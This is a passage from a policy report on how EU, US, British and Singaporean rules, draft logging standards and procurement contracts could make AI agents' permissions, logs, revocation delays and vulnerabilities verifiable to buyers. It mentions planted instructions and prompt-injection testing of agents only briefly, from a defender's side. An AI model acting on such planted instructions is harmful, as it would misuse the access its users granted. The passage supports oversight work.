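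An expert with this access could verify where a permission check takes place or compare an agent's log with another system's records. The amendment does not give buyers the same right, but they could benefit from a published decision.

The EU is still deciding how to classify AI agents. The amendment lists technologies that bodies assessing high-risk AI can apply to cover. The list puts "Agentic AI" in a catch-all category for emerging technologies, although most agents run on generative models, which have their own category.

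### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products whatever their purpose, so it applies to many agents that aren't high-risk. It also covers online processing that a product needs to function. A desktop agent or a browser with a built-in agent should therefore be covered, but an agent that customers use only through a website may not be.

The duty to report vulnerabilities has applied since September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how to protect themselves.

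This duty would probably not have applied to the flaw Guan found in three coding agents, even if it had been in force. It covers flaws that malicious attackers have exploited, and Guan was a researcher who reported his findings to the vendors.

The act's remaining duties apply from December 11, 2027. One addresses silent fixes by requiring manufacturers to publicly describe a flaw once a security update that fixes it is available. The description must include the affected products, the severity and what users should do. Manufacturers may delay it in justified cases to give users time to install the update.

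The manufacturer must also give users a contact for reporting flaws, the date when security support ends, and instructions for using the product securely and removing their data when they stop using it. The buyer of an agent could learn from these instructions what remains after disconnecting it. The act doesn't expressly require a list of tools or a maximum revocation delay.

If a high-risk agent meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the law presumes that it also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer should ask to see this declaration, because it may be based on ordinary software security and include little about planted instructions.

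### American guidance and the few American duties

Most American work on agents is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers about threats, defenses, testing and monitoring. It included questions about documentation for users and about which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities if mandatory or public. Neither was among the questions NIST recommended to respondents with little time. The answers will inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

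NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that existing security principles still matter but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards.

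*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that the most common position among the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took this view. One of those frameworks, SP 800-53, is a catalog of security controls that federal agencies must use for their own systems. If NIST added controls for agents to the catalog, they could become binding on agencies and, through contracts, on vendors.

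NIST is also developing AI 300-1, the documentation templates described earlier, which cover datasets and models. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) suggests that the original topic may have included whole systems before NIST proposed to narrow it. Amironesei and Dunietz invited reviewers to suggest how to cover more components without documenting entire systems, because NIST had found no principled way to decide where to stop. An agent vendor could still use the draft, which lets organizations extend the templates with their own "profiles".

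A vendor that leaves out an item the draft marks with "shall" can't truthfully claim to follow the document, but the word creates no legal duty. If a vendor publicly makes that claim and it is false, the Federal Trade Commission can treat it as deceptive. NIST plans to submit the final version to an American committee that can propose it as an international standard. After that, NIST will be one of many participants.

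A separate NIST project on agent identity deals more directly with permissions. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how companies could identify agents, authorize their actions and trace who delegated authority to them, using existing standards where possible. The paper proposes a demonstration and puts no duties on vendors.

Existing duties in the United States mostly concern models or personal data. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new frontier models. It targets catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply without explaining how to disconnect its agent from a mailbox. Every state has a data breach law that may apply if an agent leaks certain personal information, but a breach notice comes too late to help anyone decide whether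 to connect the agent.

Federal purchasing rules apply to vendors more directly. A December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-26-04, directs agencies to obtain documents from vendors of large language models, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. These documents can cover the model inside an agent, but a model card alone may leave out the harness, so agencies should ask for a system card that lists the agent's tools and default permissions.

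### Guidance from Britain and Singapore

The British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, covers AI systems generally. It advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It also suggests they help customers assess model changes, for example by offering early access and interfaces with version numbers. Both practices would help a buyer decide whether a vendor's old test results still apply.

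Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary but deals specifically with agents. It recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy before it is deployed, choosing points at which a person must approve an action, and monitoring the agent after deployment. It also recommends telling users what the agent can do and which of their data it can access, which is closer to a disclosure of permissions than anything in the American templates.

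### Draft standards for evidence

Standards could supply detail that the laws leave out. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues would set minimum fields for audit records, which would make records from different products easier to compare. These fields don't include an action's arguments, so an auditor with only the minimum could not check policy P-7. Adding the arguments, or hashes of the long ones, would fix this.

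Two other projects deal with AI logging in general. ISO/IEC 24970 describes how AI systems should log events and what the logs should contain. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act.

The European draft could have a much greater legal effect. If the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, vendors that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Its list of log fields might then become the normal minimum for high-risk agents. A weak list would be a serious problem, because vendors could cite the standard when customers asked for more. Customers should therefore press in particular for the standard to include the arguments of each tool call and a comparison with records from outside the harness.

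### What a buyer can put in a contract

A buyer doesn't have to wait for any of these standards. The clauses below are examples, and the right numbers depend on what the agent can do.

| Subject | Example of a clause | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | "We give 14 days' notice before changing the model, safeguards, tools or default permissions. We announce urgent security fixes within one day" | Compare the notices with the versions recorded in the log |
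| Log export | "You can export every tool call, with its arguments, each hour. We keep the records for one year" | Match the export with records from the mail or file service |
| Revocation | "No action succeeds more than five minutes after you revoke access" | Run the timed test with a fresh token |
| Testing | "You may run injection and revocation tests on your own accounts. We will not suspend those accounts for it" | Run a small test before relying on the clause |
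| Incidents | "We notify you within 24 hours after we first suspect misuse of your access, and list the accounts, dates and credentials affected" | After an incident, compare the notice with the vendor's internal timeline |

When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. If the 24 hours begin only when the vendor "confirms" an incident, a slow investigation can delay the notice for weeks. The revocation deadline should start when the customer clicks "disconnect", because the vendor's server may not process the request immediately.

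A contract also needs consequences for failures, because a vendor may readily accept a five-minute limit if it loses nothing by missing it. The buyer could ask for a refund after the first failure and the right to leave without a penalty after repeated ones. The vendor should also have to explain each failure, so that the buyer can tell whether other accounts are at risk.

Vendors often depend on other companies for their models and tools, and can't give 14 days' notice of a change they learn about on the day it happens. A buyer can ask the vendor to use a fixed model version where the model's developer offers one, and to pass on every notice from its suppliers within a day. If the vendor can do neither, it should say so instead of signing a contract that promises 14 days' notice.

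Some of these terms are already compulsory in Europe. When a vendor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that lets the customer or its auditor audit the vendor. The vendor must tell the customer about a breach of that data without undue delay. If the customer has given general permission for subcontractors, the vendor must tell the customer before adding new ones. That notice could reveal that an agent is about to send data to another developer's model, but not that the current developer has replaced its model with a newer one.

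From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the vendor of a high-risk agent covered by Annex III and the companies that supply its model or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The European Union's amendment to the Act makes breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so the duty may not cover many of the tool servers that agents use.

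Large customers can negotiate such clauses, while small ones usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Even a good contract protects only the parties that signed it. If a law firm's agent sends a client's file to a stranger, the client may have no rights under the firm's contract with the vendor. Other buyers also can't use a private contract to compare products.

### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

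Supporters of mandatory disclosure think the market won't produce this information by itself, and they can point to the gaps Staufer and colleagues found in voluntary publication. A common rule would also ease the competitive pressure Brundage and colleagues described, because a vendor that published an unflattering result would know that its competitors had to publish theirs too.

The Center for Democracy & Technology makes a related argument for documenting whole systems, but as part of a voluntary standard. It wants NIST to focus on this in its future work. It also acknowledges the burden of documentation. CADE reports that it asked for clearer advice on which items to document first and how organizations could adapt the templates to their size and resources.

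Opponents of new rules emphasize cost. Businesses want standards "grounded in operational realities", as Richards (2025) wrote to NIST for the US Chamber of Commerce. EU lawmakers concluded that late standards had made compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than expected, and extended several concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Amironesei and Dunietz note that documentation takes staff time and money and can slow releases, but can also speed up later work by making information easier for colleagues to find.

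The cost of complying depends greatly on what the law requires. A small vendor would struggle to pay professional testers to attack its agent in 299 scenarios after every update. But it already has a list of its agent's tools, because the harness sends their definitions to the model, and it can look up how long its tokens last. A law could require every vendor to disclose these facts, and require expensive tests only from vendors whose agents have many users or unusually broad access.

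Critics also argue that any document about an agent will soon be out of date. This objection is strong against long annual reports, and the NIST draft acknowledges that the more a document contains, the harder it is to keep current. It is weaker against a tool list that the vendor's software generates from each new version of the product. Test results go out of date faster, but readers can allow for that if the vendor states when the test was run, on which model and with which safeguards.

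Box-ticking is a harder problem, because a vendor could fill in every field of a mandatory form with sentences as vague as "the agent asks before taking important actions". Adding more fields would not help. The rule would have to require answers that someone could prove wrong, such as a maximum delay in minutes, and give a regulator or an independent tester enough access to check them. The AI Office now has such access to some of the largest vendors' agents, but the EU has not yet required those vendors to state a maximum delay.
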